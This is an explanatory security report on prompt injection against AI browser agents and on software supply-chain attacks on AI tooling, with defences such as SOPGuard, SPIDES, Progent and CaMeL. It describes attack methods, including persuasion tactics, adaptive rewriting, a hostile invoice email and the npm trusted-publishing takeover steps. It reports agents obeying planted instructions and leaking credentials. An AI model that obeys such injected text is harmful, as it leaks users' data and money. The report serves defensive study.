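LayerX reported that the attack worked against ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. Mascellino (2026) covered it in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* on 24 June, eight months after LayerX first contacted a vendor. By then OpenAI had fixed the problem and Perplexity had closed the report without acting. Anthropic's patch had failed, according to LayerX, and the other three vendors hadn't replied.

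LayerX thinks the false arithmetic convinced the agents that real-world rules no longer applied. A simpler explanation is that the user had asked them to win, and copying the text was the next step. LayerX could have tested this by removing the false arithmetic and keeping the link, but it describes no such comparison and gives no success rate. The demonstration does show that all six products carried a credential from a logged-in site to a stranger's page at least once.

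Wu and colleagues, who often fooled agents with fake identity checks and prize offers, also examined which kinds of persuasion work best. They combined five tactics with four harmful goals across five everyday scenarios, and varied how clearly each trick conflicted with what the user wanted or knew. They ran the resulting 500 tasks on Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, LiteWebAgent and SeeAct.

Tricks that looked like the next step of the task succeeded most often (76.0%), followed by impersonating a trusted organisation (75.8%). Urgent warnings succeeded 62.6% of the time. Agents granted unnecessary permissions most often (80.9%) and gave away card or identity numbers least often (56.4%).

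A smaller experiment supports the first result. Agents had to register a user for course A using a form that ended with an unsafe request. Without any persuasion, they complied 55% of the time. Compliance rose to 78.4% when the page presented the request as a step towards registering for course A, and fell to 48.4% when it mentioned course B instead.

These rates are dated, but the ranking of the tactics may still hold, because a useful agent has to complete unexpected steps in a form. Safety instructions in the frameworks' own prompts didn't prevent the attacks. SeeAct's prompt included an instruction to stop when an action was harmful, but the model often failed to recognise that following a pop-up's instructions would be harmful.

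Wu and colleagues' defence, Supervisor, reviews each risky action before the browser carries it out. It compares the page with facts the user has supplied, such as a colleague's real email address, and checks whether the action is within the limits of the task. They report that it cut successful attacks by up to 78.1% on average and increased running time by 7.7%. But Supervisor relies partly on a language model, so a more convincing trick could fool it too.

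### What a low success rate means

Vendors have trained their models to resist hostile pages, and Anthropic now reports very low attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Claude Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

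*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, failed 1 of 148 browser tests without extra safeguards. Resistance has since improved further, according to a review of a later system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

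Even if an attack has a low success rate per attempt, the risk over many attempts can be much larger. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Repeated attempts are often not independent. If an attacker repeats the same text against the same model and task, the model will probably react similarly each time. The average can also hide differences between tasks. A 1% rate might mean that an attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the rest, in which case repeating it achieves nothing. On a general injection benchmark, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time on one attempt and 4.8% within 100 attempts. The formula would have given 45% for 100 attempts.

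An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built software that reads an agent's response to a failed injection and rewrites the text, up to 64 attempts in all. It attacked each model on 1,024 tasks, starting from injections that mostly came from live websites:

| Model | Success of the original text | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Measured after rewriting |
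|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest initial attack success rate of the four models, but attackers eventually succeeded more than twice as often against it as against Sonnet 5. The success rate of a fixed attack therefore does not reliably show which model is safer against a persistent attacker.

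Most of the successful attacks were less serious than a theft. Against Sonnet 5, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 40.6% of cases where the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, but in 7.9% of cases where the attack required the agent to change something, such as a file or message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

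A stranger's website wouldn't normally see the agent's full response or get 64 tries at attacking Ruth. But the attacker could buy access to the same agent, practise in private and publish only the version that worked, so Ruth would face that version on her first visit. Even without practice, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would work on about 1,000 of 100,000 visitors, whether or not the attempts are independent.

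### Detecting hostile pages

A detector reads a page before the agent does and blocks the page if it finds planted instructions. To test such detectors, Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, assembled 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair were identical except that one contained planted instructions, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising suspicious topics or layouts.

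The researchers also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table shows the results on accessibility snapshots. The share of missed attacks is calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23% | 5% |

At these rates, if an agent opened 50 clean pages while planning a trip, BrowseSafe-Guard would wrongly block about three of them and GPT-6 Astra about seven. BrowseSafe-Guard is cheap, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, but it had an advantage in this test because it was trained on other pages from the same collection.

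The five other detectors that Wang and colleagues tried on SOPBench did worse. One of them, an earlier version called BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of attacks, depending on the website. WebSentinel missed almost none but wrongly flagged up to 44% of clean pages.

Asking the agent's own model to look out for attacks isn't enough. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages containing injected instructions twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injected instructions, it also flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. A detector therefore has to stop the page from reaching the agent instead of relying on the agent to act on a warning.

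### Approving transfers between sites

SOPGuard, the defence by Wang and colleagues, checks where data came from and doesn't try to recognise hostile text. If Ruth used it, it would work as follows:

1. When the agent reads her webmail, the software labels the text with the webmail's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which earlier texts it used. The summary inherits their labels.
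3. Before the agent types into a page, the software compares the labels with that page's origin.
4. If they differ, the software stops and asks Ruth to approve or deny the transfer.

No leaks occurred on SOPBench with SOPGuard installed in BrowserOS. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, but it took 2% to 6% longer and the extra model calls cost money. Rewriting the planted text to make the model assign the wrong labels raised the leak rate only slightly.

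The result depends on the user, because an approved transfer doesn't count as a violation. If Ruth clicks "Approve" without reading the request, the agent sends her data and the score stays at zero. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that people often ignore warnings and grow tired of permission requests.

SOPGuard also permits any action that stays within one website. A hostile review could lead the agent to cancel Ruth's other booking on the travel site, or to post her home address in a public comment there. No data would cross between origins, so the software wouldn't prompt her about it.

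### Tracking what influenced a click

Zverev and colleagues designed SPIDES to cover these cases too. It adapts a method developed for agents that call APIs, and it tracks who wrote each piece of text and who may read it.

Ruth first lists the websites whose operators she trusts. Those operators label parts of their pages, for example marking reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as private. SPIDES treats everything on other websites as untrusted and public. Before a page reaches the model, the software replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders, so the model reads something like "Latest review: [var_2]".

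Many tasks can be done without reading the hidden text. If a task does require reading it, the agent can send the text to a second model that has no tools, and that model's answer comes back as another placeholder. The agent can also read the text directly, but the software then assumes that the text has influenced everything the agent does next.

Two rules apply before an action:

- On a trusted site, where Ruth may be logged in, the agent can click or submit a form only if no untrusted text has influenced it.
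- The agent can send private data only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision, or if the label permits the receiving site to read the data.

The software asks Ruth to approve any action that breaks the rule for that action. Her agent could book a named hotel without interrupting her, because it never reads the reviews. If she asked for the hotel with the best comments about noise, the agent might have to reveal those comments, and she would then have to approve the booking.

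Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five models on 28 imitation websites, using 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output as soon as the model reads hostile text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

The comparison makes SOPGuard look worse than it would in normal use, because models often resist hostile text and many of the attacks never crossed between websites. It still shows that checking only transfers between sites misses many attacks. SPIDES got its perfect score in a test where the researchers labelled every page correctly and assumed the user would always recognise a dangerous request.

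SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks. It completed the most with two of the five models, partly because hiding passwords from the main model kept the vendor's safety filter from blocking the task. With the other three, an unprotected agent or SOPGuard completed more. The larger drawback was interruptions, since SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

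The greatest obstacle to using SPIDES is that website operators must label their pages. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information many sites already provide, but an operator who forgets to label Ruth's messages as private leaves them unprotected. The labels also specify websites rather than people, so they can't always distinguish a message to her manager from one to a stranger on the same mail service.

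Nobody has tested all three defences against every attack described here. Their rules suggest the following results:

| Attack | Page detector | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post asks for text from Ruth's mail | Blocks the page if it recognises the attack | Asks before the agent types the text | Hides the post, and asks if the agent reveals it and then tries to send private mail |
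| Hotel review tells the agent to cancel a booking on the same site | Blocks the page if it recognises the attack | Does nothing | Hides the review, and asks if the agent reveals it and then tries to cancel |
| BioShocking | May find no obvious command to flag | Asks before the agent enters the credential in the game | Asks, if GitHub has labelled the credential as private |
| Prize offer asks for a card number that Ruth typed in her request | May find no obvious command to flag | Does nothing, because the number came from no website | Probably allows it on an untrusted site, because it treats her request as public |

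Ruth can avoid the last problem by keeping card numbers out of her requests.

A website may also learn private facts from what an agent chooses, even if the agent never types them. If Ruth's agent reads in her mail about a confidential meeting with a company and then picks the hotel next to its office, the travel site could guess whom she is visiting. *AgentTell* (2026) measured such leaks across six models and 9,760 sessions, without hostile text and with the same-origin policy intact. Ruth might reveal as much by booking the hotel herself, but she would know which facts she had used to choose it.

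## Which checks before installation work?

Pinning package versions and waiting before installing new releases would have kept most of the hijacked packages of 2026 off a company's machines. Signatures and build records were less effective because several attackers published through the victim's own release process. Scanners catch some malicious code, but they work poorly on skills, which are mostly prose.

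### Pinning by hash

Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact, checked version. A pin that uses only a label, such as a version number, is weak because an attacker who takes over the publisher's account may be able to attach the label to a different file. TeamPCP did this to a Trivy component in March 2026.

A stronger pin uses a hash, a fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. Changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. It works as follows:

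1. A developer chooses a version, and a tool records the hashes of that package and all its dependencies.
2. At every later installation, the installer computes the hashes of the files it has downloaded.
3. If one doesn't match, the installation stops.

A match proves that the file is the one the developer recorded, but the file may have been malicious from the start. Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. A company that had pinned mcp-remote to version 0.1.15 would still be open to the attack that version 0.1.16 fixed.

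In March, people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were protected because LiteLLM had pinned the versions of the image's dependencies. In October, the attackers controlled the release process, so the official images contained the malware too. Cornelißen reports that the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to infected images. A server that fetched `main-stable` during that time could have received the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade, while a server pinned to the hash of an earlier image would have kept that image. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean-language summary, reports that customers who used LiteLLM's separate enterprise registry were also safe.

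### Waiting before an update

A company that pins its dependencies to specific versions still has to update them sometimes, and it could do so just after a malicious version is released. With a waiting period, the installer refuses any version less than, say, seven days old, which gives other people time to find malware in it.

PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions within hours in both attacks. In March it took about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, or two and a half hours according to PyPI's incident report, and in October it took less than two hours. Waiting seven days, or even one, before installing a new release would have avoided both attacks. Neither wait would have helped with the copied Paperclip skills, which stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they became malicious.

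Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) warns that a public patch can immediately show attackers how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. Attackers exploited the flaw in LiteLLM's database within 36 hours of its disclosure, so a company that waited a week to apply the fix would have been exposed for five and a half days. LiteLLM now plans to offer fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before releasing them publicly.

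A company without access to such a registry could wait by default and let a person approve urgent fixes early. The reviewer would need to confirm from an independent source that the flaw exists, because an attacker can call a malicious release a security fix.

GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing an update. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes a heated argument among programmers about such delays. One commenter called them the lowest-tech solution they had seen in a long while. Another replied that a delay gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on detection rules that need constant updating.

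Another weakness of waiting is that it depends on someone else installing the package first. The March attack was discovered because the malware crashed the machine of an engineer who had installed it. If everybody waited a week, some malware would probably go undetected for that week. But registries and security companies examine new packages without waiting for customers to install them, so the wait would still be useful.

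### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file by using a private key to compute a short value from the file's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check this value. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file. It does not show that the file is safe or that the publisher meant to release it.

LiteLLM's October release had a valid signature because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed it. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and in November switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity to a signing service for each release. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped the October attackers, because they used the pipeline itself.

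Some programmers in InfoQ's account want authors to sign packages personally, as developers of Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. This could have helped in October if the signing key had been on an engineer's own device, where the pipeline couldn't access it. One commenter replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish updates and there is a delay. npm has declined for a decade to add author signing, arguing that it would deter contributors.

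### What build provenance proves

Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was made. It names the source repository, the workflow (the automated script that built the package) and the system that ran it. The record helps against an impostor who uploads a package from their own computer. In March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM straight to PyPI. If LiteLLM had been issuing provenance records, a user who required one from its pipeline would have rejected that upload.

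The attack on TanStack's JavaScript packages on 11 May 2026 showed the limits of this check. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis from the project behind a widely used standard for build security, describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the real project's access.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow reused later.
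3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code read its identity token from memory and used it to publish malicious packages.

An attacker published 84 malicious package files, all with valid provenance records that listed the correct repository, workflow and branch (line of development). Users couldn't have told these records from those of genuine releases.

npm's built-in provenance meets the SLSA standard's Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing identity. SLSA says Level 3 would have prevented the attack on TanStack. It would not have prevented LiteLLM's October release, in which attackers used a genuine pipeline to build a malicious copy, because Level 3 doesn't rule out malicious source code or build settings.

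Provenance is more useful when someone checks its contents as well as its validity. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how 15 of Red Hat's npm packages were hijacked. The public record for one malicious version shows that it came from a branch called "oidc-b67eedca". A user who accepted releases only from the project's usual branch could have rejected it. That check wouldn't have worked for TanStack, where the branch was correct. However, both of the workflow runs that published the TanStack malware had ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the attack by hours.

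Users can also compare a package with its public source code, as the Mozilla.ai guide *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends. This would have exposed the malicious code in the March versions of LiteLLM, because that code was never in the public source. The comparison takes more work than checking a signature, but an independent party can rebuild packages from source for many users.

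### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Trusted publishing replaces long-lived publishing tokens, like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March, with credentials that expire within minutes. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the workflow receives a credential when it runs. npm made this generally available in July 2025. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that every package published this way includes provenance.

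As the JavaScript blog Adventures in Nodeland explains, trusted publishing checks who published something but not whether that person meant to. Mozilla.ai's guide goes too far in saying that with this method "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". According to Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM began moving to trusted publishing after March, yet the October attacker published a release using two engineers' stolen tokens. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

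In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's version of the system, which it called SlugFest. It let an attacker publish someone else's package without stealing anything:

1. A maintainer sets up trusted publishing for a repository and later renames or deletes it.
2. The attacker creates a new repository under the old name, with a workflow file of the expected name.
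3. The workflow runs, and GitHub gives it an identity token. The token contains the repository's name and the permanent ID numbers of the repository and its owner.
4. npm checks the name but not the ID numbers, and lets the attacker publish a new version.

Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package it controlled. The release had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. But that repository had the maintainer's old name, so a user who compared only names might not have noticed the switch.

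Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred per package, so most were obscure. GitHub blocks reuse of some popular repository names, but Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said the count included only names an attacker could claim. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing setup now expires after 48 hours if nobody has used it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether this also protects setups that had published packages before the change.

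Such flaws matter more when agents install software. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The estimate comes from a few dozen organisations and may not apply to others. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, though the package was not necessarily malicious.

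### The checks against real attacks

The table shows how three checks would have worked against the year's attacks and Bloom's demonstration.

| Incident | Hash of an earlier version | Seven-day wait | Valid signature or provenance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Safe | Safe | Safe only if LiteLLM had issued provenance |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Safe | Probably safe | Not safe, provenance was valid |
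| Copied Paperclip skills, July 2026 | Safe with a copy from before 11 July | Not safe | Not safe, the attacker was the real publisher |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Safe | Safe | Not safe, LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malware |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Safe | Safe | Unknown |
| npm flaw, demonstration only | Safe | Depends how soon someone notices | Not safe, provenance was valid |

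Pinning looks perfect here only because of the table's assumption that the company hadn't updated yet. In practice, the company needs both to pin versions and to wait before installing new ones.

A software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product, would have prevented none of these attacks, but it helps afterwards. On 24 March, a company that used CrewAI could have checked the list to see whether LiteLLM had come with it, instead of searching every machine. However, the list normally wouldn't have included Trivy.

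### When scanners disagree

Malware scanners can examine a package before anyone installs it. Koc and colleagues, who collected 67,453 skills from ClawHub, compared three of them:

- VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines and mainly recognises known malware in code files.
- Static analysis searches code and text for risky patterns, such as access to credentials.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which relies partly on a language model, looks for risks in a skill's instructions and the permissions it needs.

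The scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Any two of them overlapped on at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. Only 468 skills (0.69% of the sample) were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

This doesn't show which scanner was right, because the study had no human-checked labels to compare them with. Its labels came from ClawHub's automated review, in which a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, judged each skill after reading the results of all three scanners. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the review rated malicious (72.8%), but this is not a detection rate, because VirusTotal's own results had influenced the verdicts. The review could also have missed malicious skills. Koc and colleagues plan to release a human-labelled set.

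The scanners disagree because they look for different things. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills the review considered suspicious but only 6.8% of the malicious ones. It flags skills that could do a lot of damage, many of which are not malicious. A registry that blocked everything SkillSpector flagged would lose at least 28% of its skills. If it blocked only what all three scanners flagged, it would let through most of what any single scanner had flagged.

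### Why prose is hard to scan

Most skills contain no code files, so an antivirus engine has little to examine. A scanner can search their instructions for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can always reword those phrases.

The same sentence can also be harmless in one skill and malicious in another. Ruth's expense skill might contain an instruction to read her invoices and upload them to a web address, which is theft unless the address belongs to the expense service. To classify the instruction correctly, a scanner needs information about the skill's purpose, the agent's access and the address's owner. The harmful instruction may also be somewhere else, as with some of the Paperclip copies.

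A language model can use more of this context than a pattern search can, but it has to read text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

### What was audited and what runs later

A skill can change after it passes an audit. The publisher may update it, or malware may edit the copy on the user's computer. *SIGIL*, a system described by Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, ties the audited version to the one that the agent loads:

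1. Several auditors review a new skill independently. They put up a deposit and can lose some of it for a vote that later turns out to be wrong.
2. If they approve the skill, a registry stores its contents or hash, along with a list of the permissions it may use. Nobody can change this record unnoticed.
3. Each time an agent needs the skill, a loader compares the skill's hash with the record. It refuses a skill that doesn't match and enforces the list of permissions.

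Shen and colleagues tested this on 1,079 public skills. The loader caught every change to a local copy. The auditors judged 97.6% of skills correctly and missed 1.5% of the malicious ones. At the same error rate, they would misjudge about 1,600 skills on a registry the size of ClawHub. Contacting the registry took 0.05 to 0.16 seconds per skill, which a user would hardly notice.

The results assume that honest auditors hold most of the voting weight and that attackers can't replace the loader. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to build the loader into their products and make every skill go through it. The hash covers only the skill, not what the skill downloads. The Paperclip copies contained instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the skill, so the list of permissions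 would have to block the download.

Remote MCP servers are harder to check, because the user never has the code and can't compute its hash. Storing a hash of a tool's description reveals a change in the text but not in what the tool does. A developer who can run a server's code can test it in isolation, as Tan and colleagues did with MCP-SandboxScan, but this shows only how a tool behaved when it was tested, and the fake Postmark server would have passed for 15 versions.

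### What registries require

npm now scans every package for malware before making it available, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). It also offers staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A trusted workflow can only submit versions for approval unless the maintainer has also allowed it to publish directly, which GitHub advises against.

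Staged publishing addresses the main weakness of provenance, because an attacker who controls the workflow still needs a maintainer's approval to publish. It would probably have stopped the attack on TanStack, unless a maintainer had approved the malicious versions. A similar step might have stopped LiteLLM's October release. Jensen and Wang say the owner's stolen token could get past GitHub's requests for a second factor, but they don't report that the attacker had anyone's actual second factor.

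*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) summarises other changes that GitHub made this year. npm version 12 no longer runs installation scripts by default. This blocks a common way to start malware, although the MemOS attackers had already found other ways. npm also stops important accounts from making changes for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or logs in with a recovery code. This delay helps little if the real author no longer reads mail at the account's original address. One critic in InfoQ's account described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which was enough to reset the password.

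ClawHub scans and evaluates each skill before listing it, and publishes a card describing the skill and its risks. Signing skills is still only a proposal at ClawHub. Shen and colleagues cite audits of other large skill marketplaces that found undetected malicious skills and unnoticed changes made after publication.

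## What limits the damage while an agent is running?

Checks before installation will miss some attacks, so a company also has to limit what a hostile component can do once it is running. Rules on tool calls can stop most attacks that work by misleading the model, though the strictest designs also prevent the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. These rules do little against a hijacked library, which can do harm without misleading the model. To contain the library, a company needs to run the whole host in a sandbox and keep the keys in a separate program.

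Suppose Ruth asks her agent, "Find the invoice from my Lisbon hotel and file the cost." The room cost €140. A stranger who knows about the trip has sent her an email with the subject "Lisbon hotel invoice". It gives the total as €1,400 and tells the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address for an audit.

### Keys that the model never sees

A credential broker is a program that holds an agent's keys and makes requests on its behalf. With a broker, filing the claim works like this:

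1. The model requests the claim. The request names the expense service but contains no key.
2. The host passes the request to the broker, which checks that this agent may file claims.
3. The broker adds the key and sends the request to the expense service.
4. The broker returns the answer to the host without the key.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a broker that uses each credential only for one preset web address, so a hostile email can't cause the credential to be sent elsewhere. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare in which the broker runs in its own container (an isolated environment for a program) beside the agent's. An attacker who takes over the agent's container can send requests through the broker but can't copy the credentials.

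A broker prevents theft better than it prevents misuse. If Ruth's agent may send mail, the broker will send the invoices to the stranger unless another rule forbids it. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) reduce this risk by limiting the broker to narrow, predefined actions. They have built a prototype and set out a plan for testing it.

Some tools need a token of their own, and the broker can issue one that expires quickly. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), tokens last 60 seconds for Kubernetes and 15 minutes for AWS, the shortest time AWS supports. Even 60 seconds may be enough for automated malware, so it helps to tie the token to one program as well. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a standard called DPoP, in which the program must use a private key to prove that the token belongs to it. A thief who copied only the token couldn't use it, whereas the thieves who stole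 OAuth tokens from Salesloft could use them. Malware that stays on the program's machine may still be able to use the private key.

### A list of permitted destinations

A sandbox can restrict a program to a list of network addresses. Ruth's agent needs to reach its model vendor, her mail server, the expense service and the travel website. If the agent followed the hostile email's instructions and tried to upload the invoices to the stranger's website, the sandbox would block the connection.

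But the mail server is on the list, so the agent could email the invoices instead. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that any sandbox that allows email has this weakness, because an injected instruction can make the agent send data out in a plausible message. The attack on Claude Cowork also used an approved destination, uploading files to Anthropic's own API with the attacker's key. A broker that replaced any key in a request with the company's own would have sent those files to the company's account.

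### The email meets Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check every tool call against written rules. A language model writes the first rules from Ruth's request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside text. In simplified form, they might be:

```
allow search_mail   when query contains "Lisbon hotel"
allow file_expense  when trip == "Lisbon"
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a "forbid" rule overrides an "allow" rule. The attack would go like this:

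1. The agent searches Ruth's mail, which the first rule allows. The stranger's email enters the prompt.
2. The model follows the email and requests `send_mail` with the invoices and the outside address.
3. No rule allows `send_mail`, so Progent blocks the call. It returns an error that reminds the agent of Ruth's request.
4. The agent files the claim. If it believed the email, it files €1,400, because the second rule sets no limit on the amount.

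Progent stops the theft but not the false claim. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

Some tasks need permissions that nobody could predict at the start. If Ruth asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email says, the rules have to change after the agent reads it. The language model then proposes new rules, but a hostile email may have influenced them. Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a set of rules P allows. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

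A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing the old rules didn't. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true together, checks this by looking for a call that P′ allows and P forbids. If it finds one, someone has to approve the change. The stranger's email might fool the model into proposing a rule for `send_mail`, but the rule wouldn't take effect unless Ruth, or an automatic setting, approved it.

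### The email meets CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps untrusted text from the model that plans the task. It builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A reading model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

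For Ruth's request, the program might be:

```
mail   = search_mail("Lisbon hotel invoice")
amount = ask_reader("What is the total?", mail)
file_expense("Lisbon", amount)
```

The same email then has these effects:

1. The planning model writes all three lines before anything opens the email.
2. The interpreter runs the search and labels the result as untrusted.
3. The reading model receives the email. It may want to obey, but it can only return an answer to the question about the total.
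4. The interpreter stores the answer, €1,400, with a label that shows it came from the email.
5. Before filing the claim, the interpreter checks the label against a security policy. The policy could refuse an amount from an unknown sender. If it doesn't, the false claim goes through.

The agent never tries to forward the invoices, because the program has no line for sending mail. If Ruth had asked it to email someone whose address was in a message, the stranger could have supplied a different address. The label would then let the interpreter block private data from being sent to an address from an untrusted source.

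CaMeL checks these policies as each tool call comes up, so a task may fail near the end after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. One of their policies is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every possible path", and "tainted" means influenced by an untrusted source. The agent may therefore send money only if no untrusted source influenced the recipient or the amount. If a program could break the policy, CaMeLoT gives the planning model an example of how that could happen and prompts it to write a new program.

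CaMeL has more difficulty with tasks like "do whatever my manager's email says", because the planning model can't read the email. Web pages are also hard to plan for, so the program needs branches such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) showed that a fake cookie notice could steer an agent into a branch that helped the attacker, even though the program hadn't changed. The system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) gives each branch its own list of permitted tools and destinations, which limits what the attacker gains.

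### Protection and finished tasks

The AgentDojo benchmark places hostile text in an agent's simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts, then measures how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Shi and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing completed tasks much, even when software approved every request for new permissions. The first set of rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%. Approval would have been needed for 6% of rule changes, and no attack succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed them.

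Two later papers ran Progent and CaMeL alongside their own systems. The *Kairos* figures are for one of the three agent models it tested.

| Comparison | System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| *Kairos* (2026) | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
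| | Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% |

The developers of a competing system ran each comparison and may have tuned their own system more carefully. But in both comparisons, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack and completed about half as many tasks as Progent. The task result is hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. On the more open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), CaMeL completed nothing with any of four models. No attack succeeded there either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks.

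AgentDojo's attacks are also too weak to test newer models. In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 194 of them without any added defence. The same models did worse against hostile tool descriptions and skills. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, attacks succeeded in 35.6% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 9.6% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

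Like Progent, ClawGuard has a model write rules before the agent opens any outside content, but it also asks the user to confirm them. The rules cover commands, files and network destinations. ClawGuard blocks anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a permitted list and asks the user about the rest, including commands that seem disguised. Fixed rules set by the company take priority, so Ruth couldn't accidentally give the agent access to stored passwords.

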